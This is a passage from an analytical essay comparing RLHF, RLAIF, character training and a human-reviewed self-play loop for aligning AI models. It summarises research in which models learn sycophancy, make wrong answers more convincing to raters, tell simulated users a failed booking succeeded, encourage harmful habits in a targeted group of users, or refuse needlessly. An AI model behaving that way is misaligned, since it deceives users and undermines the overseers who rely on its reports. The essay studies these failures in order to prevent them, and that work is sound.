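There is much less evidence on values. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review of 94 papers on value alignment, of which 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences in place of values.

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six open models for safety, using DPO on pairs of answers from several sources. The safest models learned from their own answers, with a reward model picking the best and worst. Pairing a stronger model's answer with the model's own gave the worst results, and answers that people had chosen also did worse than self-generated pairs. The researchers suggest that models learned to recognize the other source's style rather than to be safe. A simple classifier could easily tell GPT-4o's answers from the model's own, and training on those pairs reached almost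 zero error within a few steps.

This result supports using pools of closely related variants, at least for safety, though outside answers had helped in Tsai and colleagues' tests of general instruction following. The experiment does not show that people are unnecessary, because reward models usually learn from human labels. The test also counted only harmful answers to hostile requests, so a model that refused everything would have passed it.

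Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared moral judgements directly. Three people and several models judged each of 500 short scenarios and, for many of them, chose reasons from a fixed list. Three leading models matched the majority of people 88% to 89% of the time, while people agreed with one another 88% of the time. (The figures are not quite comparable, since matching a majority is easier than matching one person.)

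The reasons differed more. On everyday moral questions, the overlap between the reasons that two people chose averaged 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.69 between two leading models but only 0.35 between a person and a model. An AI judge could therefore pass a check for the wrong reasons and then diverge from people once the variants present new kinds of cases. A second AI judge might well diverge in the same way.

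Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* that LLM judges were unreliable at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting overt harm such as violence. Different judges often disagreed about the same output.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) comes closest to testing automatic selection against human judgement on values. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to contested prompts. A model that ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour, agreed with people about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

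OpenAI then tried two ways of improving the rules. In one, a model proposed changes and the program kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the feedback and proposed changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automatic process missed, but reading all the feedback by hand does not scale. OpenAI reports no overall score for either approach, so the example shows what occasional human review can add, but not how often it does so.

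### Character training

Among methods used in practice, the one most similar to the loop is probably *character training*, which shapes broad traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Anthropic's *Claude’s Character* (2024) describes how the company did this for Claude 3. Staff listed the traits they wanted. Claude wrote messages that would bring out a trait, such as questions about values, and produced several answers to each, guided by the traits. It then ranked the answers by how well they fitted the traits, and Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings.

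In Anthropic's character training, people labelled none of the answers, but researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour and adjusted the list of traits. The method therefore has variants in the form of different answers, a model that judges its own answers, and occasional human review. The reviewers edit the descriptions of traits, whereas in the self-play procedure they choose between variants. Anthropic gives no figures for how often staff intervened or how much the training changed Claude.

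In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version of character training and used it to give three small open models 11 characters each, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each character and revised them after testing early models. A larger model answered prompts in character, and the small model learned by DPO to prefer those answers to its own. The small model then trained on 10,000 descriptions it had written of itself and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. These conversations were not self-play in the competitive sense, because they had no winner.

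To measure the effect of training, Maiya and colleagues let each model choose which of two traits to display, and a judge guessed which it had chosen. The average correlation between the three models' rankings of about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so written descriptions can move different models towards a similar character.

Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that training Claude on demonstrations of good behaviour was often insufficient, and that teaching it why some actions are better than others could work better. Doing both seemed most effective. A loop that trains only on winning answers gives the model only demonstrations, so developers might get more from each round by adding explanations of why those answers won.

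### RLHF with a different sampler?

On one view, the loop is just RLHF with a different way of producing answers. Repeatedly picking answers and retraining can reach the same distribution as RLHF with a KL penalty, and RLHF already compares several samples from one model. Christiano and colleagues went back to people for more judgments during training in 2017. Xu and colleagues describe their mix of AI labels and human corrections as a form of RLHF, and that description also fits an answer-level loop.

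Even so, methods with the same objective can produce different models, as GRPO and the evolution strategy did when both were rewarding short answers.

The case for a real difference is stronger for model-level variants. RLHF usually averages the scores of separate answers. Suppose one coding variant reports 80% of the flaws in every kind of program it writes, while another reports all of them in small scripts and none in security software. If scripts contain 80% of the flaws, a reward that counts every report equally gives both variants the same score. A person who saw both records would probably reject the second. Developers could give a larger reward for reporting security flaws, but only if they anticipated the problem.

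RLHF can compare complete transcripts of long tasks, much as Swamy and colleagues compared whole robot episodes, so long tasks alone don't require comparing whole variants. Comparing whole variants becomes useful when a pattern of behavior spans several tasks. No published experiment appears to have asked people to choose between variants based on such patterns, and each vote on Chatbot Arena concerned only one conversation.

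Supporters can also argue that a pool keeps several acceptable characters. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes how the labellers for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, considered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but training reduced their feedback to a single reward. EvoPref's archive, by contrast, kept variants that balanced such qualities differently. However, Maiya and colleagues made 11 characters without any selection, and ordinary selection tends to eliminate variety unless developers protect it. A pool's added benefit is that people can choose a character after seeing how it behaves, rather than from a description. OpenAI mentions multiple defaults for different value systems as possible future work.

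### What a single choice leaves out

Choosing between whole variants uses human time inefficiently. A careful person might read all 800 notes from the pool to make a single pick, but a pick between two variants provides at most one bit of information, and a pick from eight provides at most three. Over 20 rounds, one pick from eight per round gives at most 60 bits, while 750 labels on separate pairs can give up to 750.

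The pick also doesn't show which trait decided it. Suppose people care equally about four unrelated traits, including candour, and the variants differ equally in each. The correlation between people's choices and candour is at most 1/√4, or 0.5, and with 16 such traits it falls to 0.25. If the spread in candour is 15 percentage points and people keep the best of eight variants, candour rises by about 11 points with four traits and 5 with 16, compared with 21 if people judged candour alone. A reward model can learn how much each trait matters from thousands of separate labels, but a few picks can't show this.

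Even an ordinary label omits how strongly the person prefers the winner. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that also asking for the strength of the preference produced models with higher preference ratings. People can also give reasons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 participants rate and write criteria for good answers to contested questions. Scores based on the criteria predicted individual choices between new answers a little over 60% of the time and matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs.

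Training can even assign credit word by word. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) rewarded small models for each token to which another model assigned a high probability. One model beat its original version 70% of the time when the rewards came from a model of a different family, compared with 63% when they came from the original version itself. This reward could make models less candid, since "everything works" may be the most predictable thing to write.

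A sensible compromise is for people to label individual pairs, with reasons, and for developers to add up the results for each variant. People can then review these totals, such as each variant's disclosure rate by type of program, before making the final choice. This keeps the detail and lets them see patterns across tasks.

### What outsiders can inspect

Published principles are easier to read than a hundred thousand labels. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude and is the final authority for its other training guidance. But Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Open Character Training*, stresses in a lecture that a constitution is an input to training, not a description of how the finished model behaves. Readers still need to test the model to find out how it behaves.

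The judge's labels can also be hard to check. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, had a language model record ten simple attributes, such as whether a request asks for practical steps and whether the answer refuses. Eight fixed rules turned these into verdicts, and a fixed ranking of the verdicts decided which answer won. Anyone with the records can recompute a label without running the model again. But the records don't guarantee good labels. A model trained on 465 of these labels refused 85% of toxic prompts, but also 41% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

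A self-play loop could leave a fuller record than RLHF or RLAIF. If developers saved the variants, tasks and choices from each round, an outside group could repeat the comparisons and see when the judge began to disagree with people. The group would need access to the old weights, which companies rarely release for their leading models.

### When each method is the better choice

RLHF makes most sense when people can recognize good behaviour but can't describe it well enough for an AI judge, and developers can afford thousands of human labels. It is also safer in areas such as financial advice, where AI judges are unreliable, if the human labellers have the expertise.

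RLAIF is better when developers can state the value in a few sentences and a judge can apply them accurately, as with overt threats of violence. It is also convenient when the rules are likely to change. Developers who want a particular character can start with character training, which needs no pool of competing models.

The loop's extra computing is worthwhile when important differences appear only across many tasks, the variants actually differ, and the judge stays reliable for at least a few rounds between checks. Developers can test the first condition before building the whole system by asking one group of people to choose between complete records and another to label separate pairs from the same records. If both groups consistently favour the same variants, RLHF or RLAIF will probably be enough and take less work.

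## Errors that human choices correct, and errors that they reward

More human labels improve a model only if people choose the behaviour its developers want. People reliably reject some errors, but they overlook others and even prefer a few, so the same training loop can make a model more polite and less honest.

### Four conditions for correcting an error

Human choices remove an error from a model when four conditions hold:

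1. *Variation*: some variants in the pool make the error less often than others.
2. *Visibility*: the difference shows in the outputs that people compare.
3. *Preference*: people who see the difference choose the output without the error.
4. *Inheritance*: the update passes the winner's advantage on to the next model.

Variation is the same as spread, and inheritance is the breeder's heritability. Visibility and preference together determine agreement. Suppose people compare a coding note that admits a flaw with one that hides a similar flaw. They notice the hidden flaw in a share v of the pairs, and then prefer the frank note with probability p. When they miss it, they prefer the frank note with probability q. The frank note's win rate is

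v × p + (1 − v) × q

Suppose people choose the frank note 90% of the time when they notice the flaw that the other note hides (p = 90%). When they don't notice it, they could easily choose the frank note only 35% of the time (q = 35%), because a program with an admitted flaw looks worse than one that seems to have none. If people notice the hidden flaw in 20% of pairs, the frank note wins only 46% of the time, and selection makes the model less candid. They would have to notice it in about 27% of pairs for the frank note to break even.

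### Rudeness, needless refusal and concealed flaws

Rudeness should be easy to correct. A model's answers often differ in tone, and readers notice insults at once and few want them. Tone also runs through the whole answer, so polite answers provide plenty of training signal.

Needless refusals also vary and are easy to see. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used conversation logs in which the same model had refused a request in one conversation and answered a nearly identical one in another. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Kireyev also cites a 2025 analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%.

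People also dislike refusals that developers want to keep. Kireyev studied prompts that a moderation system had given at least a slight risk score, so some of those refusals were probably warranted. In the user study in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found its behaviour, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. People reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. A loop that selects for general preference could therefore remove warranted refusals along with needless ones.

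Developers can avoid this by sorting the prompts first. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes a reward for prompts known to be harmless. It averages a helpfulness score with a judge's verdict on whether the model refused. A loop could likewise ask people to choose between refusals and answers only when the prompt is known to be harmless. Someone still has to decide which prompts are harmless, but they can do so without seeing an answer that might sway them.

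Concealed flaws are the hardest of the three. Even if the pool contains frank notes and raters want candour, they can't tell a note that hides a crash from an honest note about a program that works. Developers can make the concealment visible by planting a flaw and telling the raters where it is. In the example, the frank note would then win 90% of the time instead of 46%.

### How little good data can reverse broad misbehaviour

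Obvious errors can take surprisingly little training to correct. The best-known case is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied the effect by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then asking it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A grader counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

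The researchers then continued training the misaligned model on good examples. After 35 steps with four examples of secure code each, only 0.1% of its answers still counted as misaligned, and these came down to one ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, left 0.5%. About 140 good examples thus reversed most of the broad effect of 6,000 bad ones. (Wang and colleagues give the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another.)

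They think the bad code strengthened a character the model had already learned from its original training data. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into recognizable features, and found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Reducing that feature's activity suppressed the misbehaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models, and adjusting those features returned misaligned models to nearly their original behaviour. If many kinds of misbehaviour depend on one character, a few good examples can reduce them all at once.

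This is encouraging evidence about inheritance because training on a small set of good answers changed behaviour well outside that set. The researchers supplied the good answers themselves, but people could easily have picked them out, since the bad ones were openly malicious.

The reversal was less complete than it appears from the headline figures. The model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider set of tests, some misbehaviour had not returned to its original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues caution that such light training may not correct other kinds of misalignment.

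Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reported a more serious qualification in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained models first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful answers. The models could pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original coding tasks. In a related experiment, they trained GPT-4o on both kinds of data mixed together. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the figure was 25% when the prompt asked for the answer inside a Python template.

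People comparing answers to the standard questions would have found almost nothing to reject. So if a faulty judge has rewarded evasive coding notes for several rounds, developers should have people choose between coding notes, even if choices between medical summaries seem to have fixed the problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*.

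OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

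The new version mostly did well in automatic tests before the launch, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy either. It weighed the testers' vague unease against the positive results from users and chose to launch.

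The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

An A/B test is a model-level comparison with a pool of two, and in this case people's choices favoured the worse variant. Part of the reason may be that people can enjoy a flattering answer once even if regular flattery would harm them. In its first post on the episode, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

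OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. A few expert raters could therefore stop the launch of a model that many users preferred. OpenAI also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. It gave no figures for the A/B test or for the model's sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the new version.

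### How selection amplifies agreement

Controlled experiments have also found that people like sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, one of which had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives, participants rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The same answers made them less inclined to act considerately towards others.

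Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training turns such preferences into a more sycophantic model. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let A be 1 if an answer agrees with it and 0 if the answer corrects it. Then

change in share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average(e^(βr))

where r is the reward and β is the strength of training, the inverse of the KL penalty's weight. This is the selection term of the Price equation with agreement as the trait. Agreement becomes more common if the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections.

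The direction can change as training gets stronger, because a few answers with very high rewards eventually outweigh the rest. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user and have a reward of 0. Of the agreeing answers, nine in ten are clumsy, with a reward of −0.5, and one in ten is persuasive, with a reward of 1. Agreeing answers then have a lower average reward than corrections. With very large pools, t rounds of picking and retraining correspond to β = t, which gives these results:

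| Round | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Start | 50% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 85% |

A human check after the first round would show that sycophancy was falling. But the persuasive answers would already be spreading, and they would dominate two rounds later.

Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or doubted the model's answer. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward model gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers made sycophancy rise with N on these questions but reduced it on the others.

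*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that asking "which response is better?" cannot distinguish better answers from more agreeable ones, however many labels people provide. But if reward models favoured corrections on most of the questions, comparisons must carry some information about the difference. The argument is stronger for the remaining questions, where collecting more labels of the same kind would probably reproduce the bias.

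Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average e^(βr) for agreeing answers / average e^(βr) for corrections)

In the example, a penalty of 0.26 would keep the share at 50% after three rounds. The paper proves that this method changes the result of RLHF as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, but does not test it in training. The method also needs a detector for agreement, and a model may learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses.

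They also conjecture that labels are more biased when people judge answers to their own prompts, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to reward an answer that repeats it. A simple precaution would be to have one group write the prompts and another judge the answers, though nobody appears to have measured its effect.

### Learning to convince raters

Sycophantic answers appeal to what people already believe. Models can also learn to make wrong answers convincing, as *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed with seven-billion-parameter models. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The researchers compared the verdicts on answers with labels from people who had no time limit, and the verdicts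 on programs with the results of a full set of software tests.

Training raised human approval of the outputs but barely changed their correctness. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a task-specific reward model and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
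|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tried. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being lazy.

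These results mean that errors can become harder for people to notice during training. The share of wrong programs that people caught fell by about a quarter, from about 70% to 52%. In the earlier example of coding notes, frank notes win 51.5% of the time if people notice the hidden flaw in 30% of pairs. If that 30% also fell by a quarter, to 22.5%, frank notes would win only about 47% of the time, and people's choices would start to make the model worse instead of improving it.

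Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a more extreme case by repeatedly training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the tool failed, which the user couldn't see. Users reacted badly to hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

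In another setting, simulated users discussed their harmful habits with the model as if it were a therapist. Only 2% of them rewarded it for encouraging the habits. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits. It still gave everyone else appropriate advice, so an average rating across all users would have looked fine.

Some remedies backfired. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about the ticket but learned to talk users out of booking one. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The experiments show that this can happen, but not how often, because the researchers designed situations in which at least some users gave exploitable feedback. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters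 are harder to exploit individually, since a model usually knows nothing about them. A loop has this protection only if its raters judge finished outputs and don't chat with the variants.

### Harris's model of capability and deception

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) examines what such mistakes could lead to over many generations. In its model, AI systems design their own successors, and people decide how much computing each system's successors receive, which is the system's *fitness*. If two systems have equal shares of the current generation and one has twice the fitness of the other, it gets twice the share of the next generation.

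Fitness may not rise, because a system can design worse successors. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only copies itself. Locked copies preserve each success, much as an archive of old variants does in a self-play loop.

Harris then supposes that people reward two things without being able to tell them apart:

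fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deceiving evaluators

The two traits also evolve independently, so a deceptive system is as likely as an honest one to design capable successors. Total fitness can then reach its maximum only if both of its parts do, so selection favours systems that are as capable and as deceptive as possible.

Even a small reward for deception eventually lets deceptive systems outnumber honest ones. Suppose capability can add up to 10 to a system's score and deception up to 0.1. Among fully capable systems, the ratio of fully deceptive systems to honest ones then grows by 1% per generation. It rises by only 22% over 20 generations but doubles about every 70. In a short run, ordinary measurement error would easily hide this advantage.

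The result depends on people rewarding deception on balance. If they caught it often enough and withdrew computing from the systems responsible, honest systems would have the highest fitness, and the same theorem would predict honesty. Harris also leaves out communication between systems and any adaptation to what people do. In the self-play procedure, developers produce the variants and can discard one for reasons its score does not capture. In both cases, human approval determines which behaviour spreads, whether or not the approval is justified.

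### Objective criteria and their limits

As a remedy, Harris proposes allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of by human judgement. Harris accepts that systems could still exploit flaws in the criteria but expects that they would not be selected specifically for deceiving people.

The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. They automatically rewarded a model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the task. Nobody judged the programs during training, yet the trained model's wrong programs misled people more often. The researchers had chosen those tests to resemble the ones people write, so other automatic criteria might do less harm. But Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight,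 although they did not become broadly misaligned.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong ones misled people far less often. An objective criterion therefore works well when it covers nearly everything that people care about. For values, it usually covers only part:

| Error | What a program can check | What still needs human judgement |
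|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | Whether the model answers prompts known to be harmless | Which prompts are harmless |
| Concealed flaws | Whether a note mentions a planted flaw | Whether the note plays the flaw down |
| Sycophancy | Whether the model corrects a false answer suggested by the user | How to respond to a user's opinions, plans and feelings |
| Rudeness | Whether an answer contains an insult from a list | Whether polite words express contempt |

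A practical compromise is to use the automatic checks as minimum requirements and let people choose among the variants that pass. A variant then can't win by hiding planted flaws, even if its notes are pleasant. It could still learn to admit only the kinds of flaws that developers plant, so developers should vary those kinds from round to round.

### Experts, delayed judgements and assistance

Expert raters can notice problems that ordinary users miss or enjoy, as OpenAI's testers partly did. But expertise alone may not be enough. The people who judged programs for Wen and colleagues all had Python experience, yet they approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. More time and several independent opinions may help as much as skill, since the labels for the reading questions came from groups of three to five people without a time limit. Expert labels therefore take longer to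 collect. At ten minutes each, a check with 125 labels takes about 21 hours instead of four. Experts may also share their employer's views. OpenAI describes its testers as people who have internalized its written rules for model behaviour, which helps them spot violations of the rules but perhaps not faults in the rules themselves.

Delayed judgements address a different problem, which is that users may reward an error before they discover it. A user who is falsely told that a ticket is booked may be satisfied until the day of the flight. If the developers ask for the user's judgement after that date, the lie loses its advantage. For the coding model, they could ask people to rate a note again after the program has been running for a week. The delay has to be long enough for the consequences to appear. In one of the settings studied by Williams and colleagues, simulated users who followed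 harmful advice had a good experience at first and rated the model more highly for it.

The loop may have completed dozens of rounds by the time a delayed label arrives, so such labels are more useful for testing the judge than for picking each round's winner. The judge fails the test if the notes it preferred turn out worse a week later.

In *assisted judging*, a program or another model helps the rater, for example by writing tests, criticizing an answer or arguing against it. This can greatly improve visibility when the help produces evidence that people can check. A test that makes the program crash on an empty file is more convincing than a model's opinion that the code looks fragile. But Wen and colleagues note that most research on such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. A similar detector had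 been almost perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it. Theirs did little better than chance on models that had learned through ordinary RLHF to mislead people.

Assistance also can't correct a preference for the error itself. Someone who misses a hidden crash will probably change their choice when a helper points it out, but someone who enjoys flattery may keep choosing it after being told what it is. Developers can ask that person a narrower question, such as whether the answer corrected the user's mistake, instead of asking about general satisfaction.

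### When raters disagree about values

Some disagreements disappear once both raters have the same information. If only one of two people noticed that a program crashes, showing the crash to the other may resolve the disagreement. Developers should share the evidence with both raters and ask again before treating a split vote as a conflict of values.

Some people want a direct correction when they are wrong, while others want reassurance first. Developers could keep both styles and let users choose, which works well as long as both include the correction.

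Personalization is riskier when it affects the content of a model's answers as well as their style. The therapy model in the experiment by Williams and colleagues gave each group of users the answers that group rewarded, which for 2% of users meant encouraging behaviour that could hurt them. These users' ratings reflected real preferences in the simulation, but few developers would want to satisfy those preferences. The objection that adults should decide for themselves what advice they receive has force when users know what the model is leaving out, but much less when the model has hidden the risks to get a better rating.

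An answer may also affect people who never rate it. A user who asks for help deceiving a business partner may prefer a model that complies, but the partner has no say. Collecting labels from more users won't represent the partner's interests if raters react mainly to how a refusal feels. Developers could ask some raters to judge from the affected person's position, and report those choices separately. No experiment discussed here has tested whether people do this well.

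Developers have to decide which values raters can vote on. If every variant has to disclose planted flaws, for example, raters' disagreements about tone can't lower the standard of honesty. But a small group then sets the standard for everyone else. That group should publish the standard and the share of raters who disagreed with it, so that people outside the company can challenge the decision.

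## Errors that the comparisons do not show, and how to check for them

Even raters who agree on a standard can apply it only to differences between the outputs they see. They can't select against an error that every variant makes, or one too rare to appear in their sample. Selection can also introduce new faults that no one is checking for, and a model may behave well only on tasks that look like tests. Developers therefore need checks that don't rely on these comparisons.

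### Errors that every variant makes

Suppose none of the eight coding variants ever warns that a program stores passwords in plain text. People still pick a winner from each pair, but both variants omit the warning, so more labels and more rounds won't correct the omission. Variants descended from one model are likely to share such gaps because they learned from the same data.

The criteria for selection can also leave gaps. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes selection among copies of a model purely in terms of how often each action earns a reward in each situation, regardless of who gives the reward. If an automatic scorer checks only whether a task is complete, it rewards the model for completing the task even when people would have wanted it to stop, so the selection doesn't teach the model when to stop.

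A whole pool can also drift together. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a two-billion-parameter model rate its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and trained it on those ratings. Most of the questions were about the model itself. All 60 runs started from the same weights and ended up somewhat different. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, but trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong calls this a toy project, but it shows how drift can go undetected. Each trained model was largely consistent with itself, so comparing its answers with the starting model's would have shown how far it had moved, but comparing them with one another would not.

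The starting model doesn't help if it has the same gap. In that case, developers can add notes from another model family or an expert to some comparisons. They can also ask raters whether a note is acceptable, not just which of two is better. For the password problem, a rater who knows the program has this flaw can mark all eight notes as failures.

### Errors too rare to appear

Suppose one in every 1,000 of the coding model's notes contains advice to switch off the firewall. In 500 comparisons, people see 1,000 notes, and the chance that none of them contains this advice is 0.999^1000, or 37%.

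Even if the advice does appear, ordinary selection does little to remove it. Suppose one variant gives the advice in one note per 1,000, and another never gives it but is otherwise equal. If people always reject the bad note, the safer variant wins 50.05% of comparisons. Detecting an advantage that small takes about 7.8 million comparisons by the earlier sample-size formula. Developers who find such an error should treat it as a failure in its own right rather than as one lost comparison among hundreds.

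Finding an error takes far fewer notes if the reviewer looks where it is likely. Suppose the model gives the bad advice only in notes on network programs, which make up 2% of its work, and does so in 5% of those notes. The overall rate is still 0.1%, so a reviewer would have to read about 3,000 random notes for a 95% chance of seeing the advice at least once, but only 59 notes on network programs. It is hard to know where to look, though. Users' complaints and testers who try to provoke failures can suggest places, but neither can show that the list is complete.

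### Traits carried along by selection on something else

Training can make a trait more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking* and compare it with the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred from 1959. He selected them only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. For a trait that shows in the text, the Price equation gives the change in its average score as Cov(ω, s), the covariance between an output's relative change in probability (ω) and its score for the trait (s). The reward doesn't appear in the formula, so a trait spreads if the outputs that show it become more likely for any reason.

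Soubki and colleagues tested this with a small Qwen model and multiple-choice arithmetic questions, rewarding only correct answers. In all but one set of runs, each question came with a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested D. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure how much the model relied on hints, they gave it 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints, and compared how often it chose a wrong answer when the hint named that answer and when the hint named another.

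After 100 updates, the models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the other runs, the hints had almost no effect by the end. A hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing among four options, but one that is right half the time helps a model that is poor at arithmetic, so following the more accurate hints was probably an easy way to earn reward.

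The reward in this experiment went only to correct answers, so it was not faulty. People choosing between answers would also have missed the copying, because a correct answer copied from a hint looks exactly like one the model worked out. The copying became visible only when the researchers deliberately supplied wrong hints. A coding model could learn to accept whatever cause a user suggests for a crash, if the users in its training tasks are usually right.

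The earlier rule for how far a value moves in one round also applies to traits nobody is selecting for. Suppose a judge picks frank notes, and franker variants also tend to refuse difficult tasks, so the judge's choices have a correlation of 0.3 with the refusal rate. If the refusal rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across variants, keeping the best of eight raises it by about 1.42 × 0.3 × 10, or 4 points, in one round. Raters who read only the notes on finished programs would not see the refusals.

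Hitchhiking can happen early in training. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues followed 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model during 20 steps of training on school mathematics. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers less active. Most of this change happened within the first three to five steps, while the model's accuracy kept improving after that. Developers who measure traits only at the end would learn that something had changed but not when, so they would not know which saved model to return to.

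Developers can forecast such changes if they know how common a trait is and how much reward it tends to earn. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes making such predictions before reinforcement learning began and comparing them with the results of 318 training runs. The predictions were more accurate when they combined a behaviour's starting frequency with its reward advantage. The developers used them to design filters and changes to the reward that suppressed template-heavy answers and needless formatting.

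Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward, much as Shapira and colleagues propose for sycophancy. The penalty can only cover traits that someone has already thought to measure.

### Traits passed on by the judge

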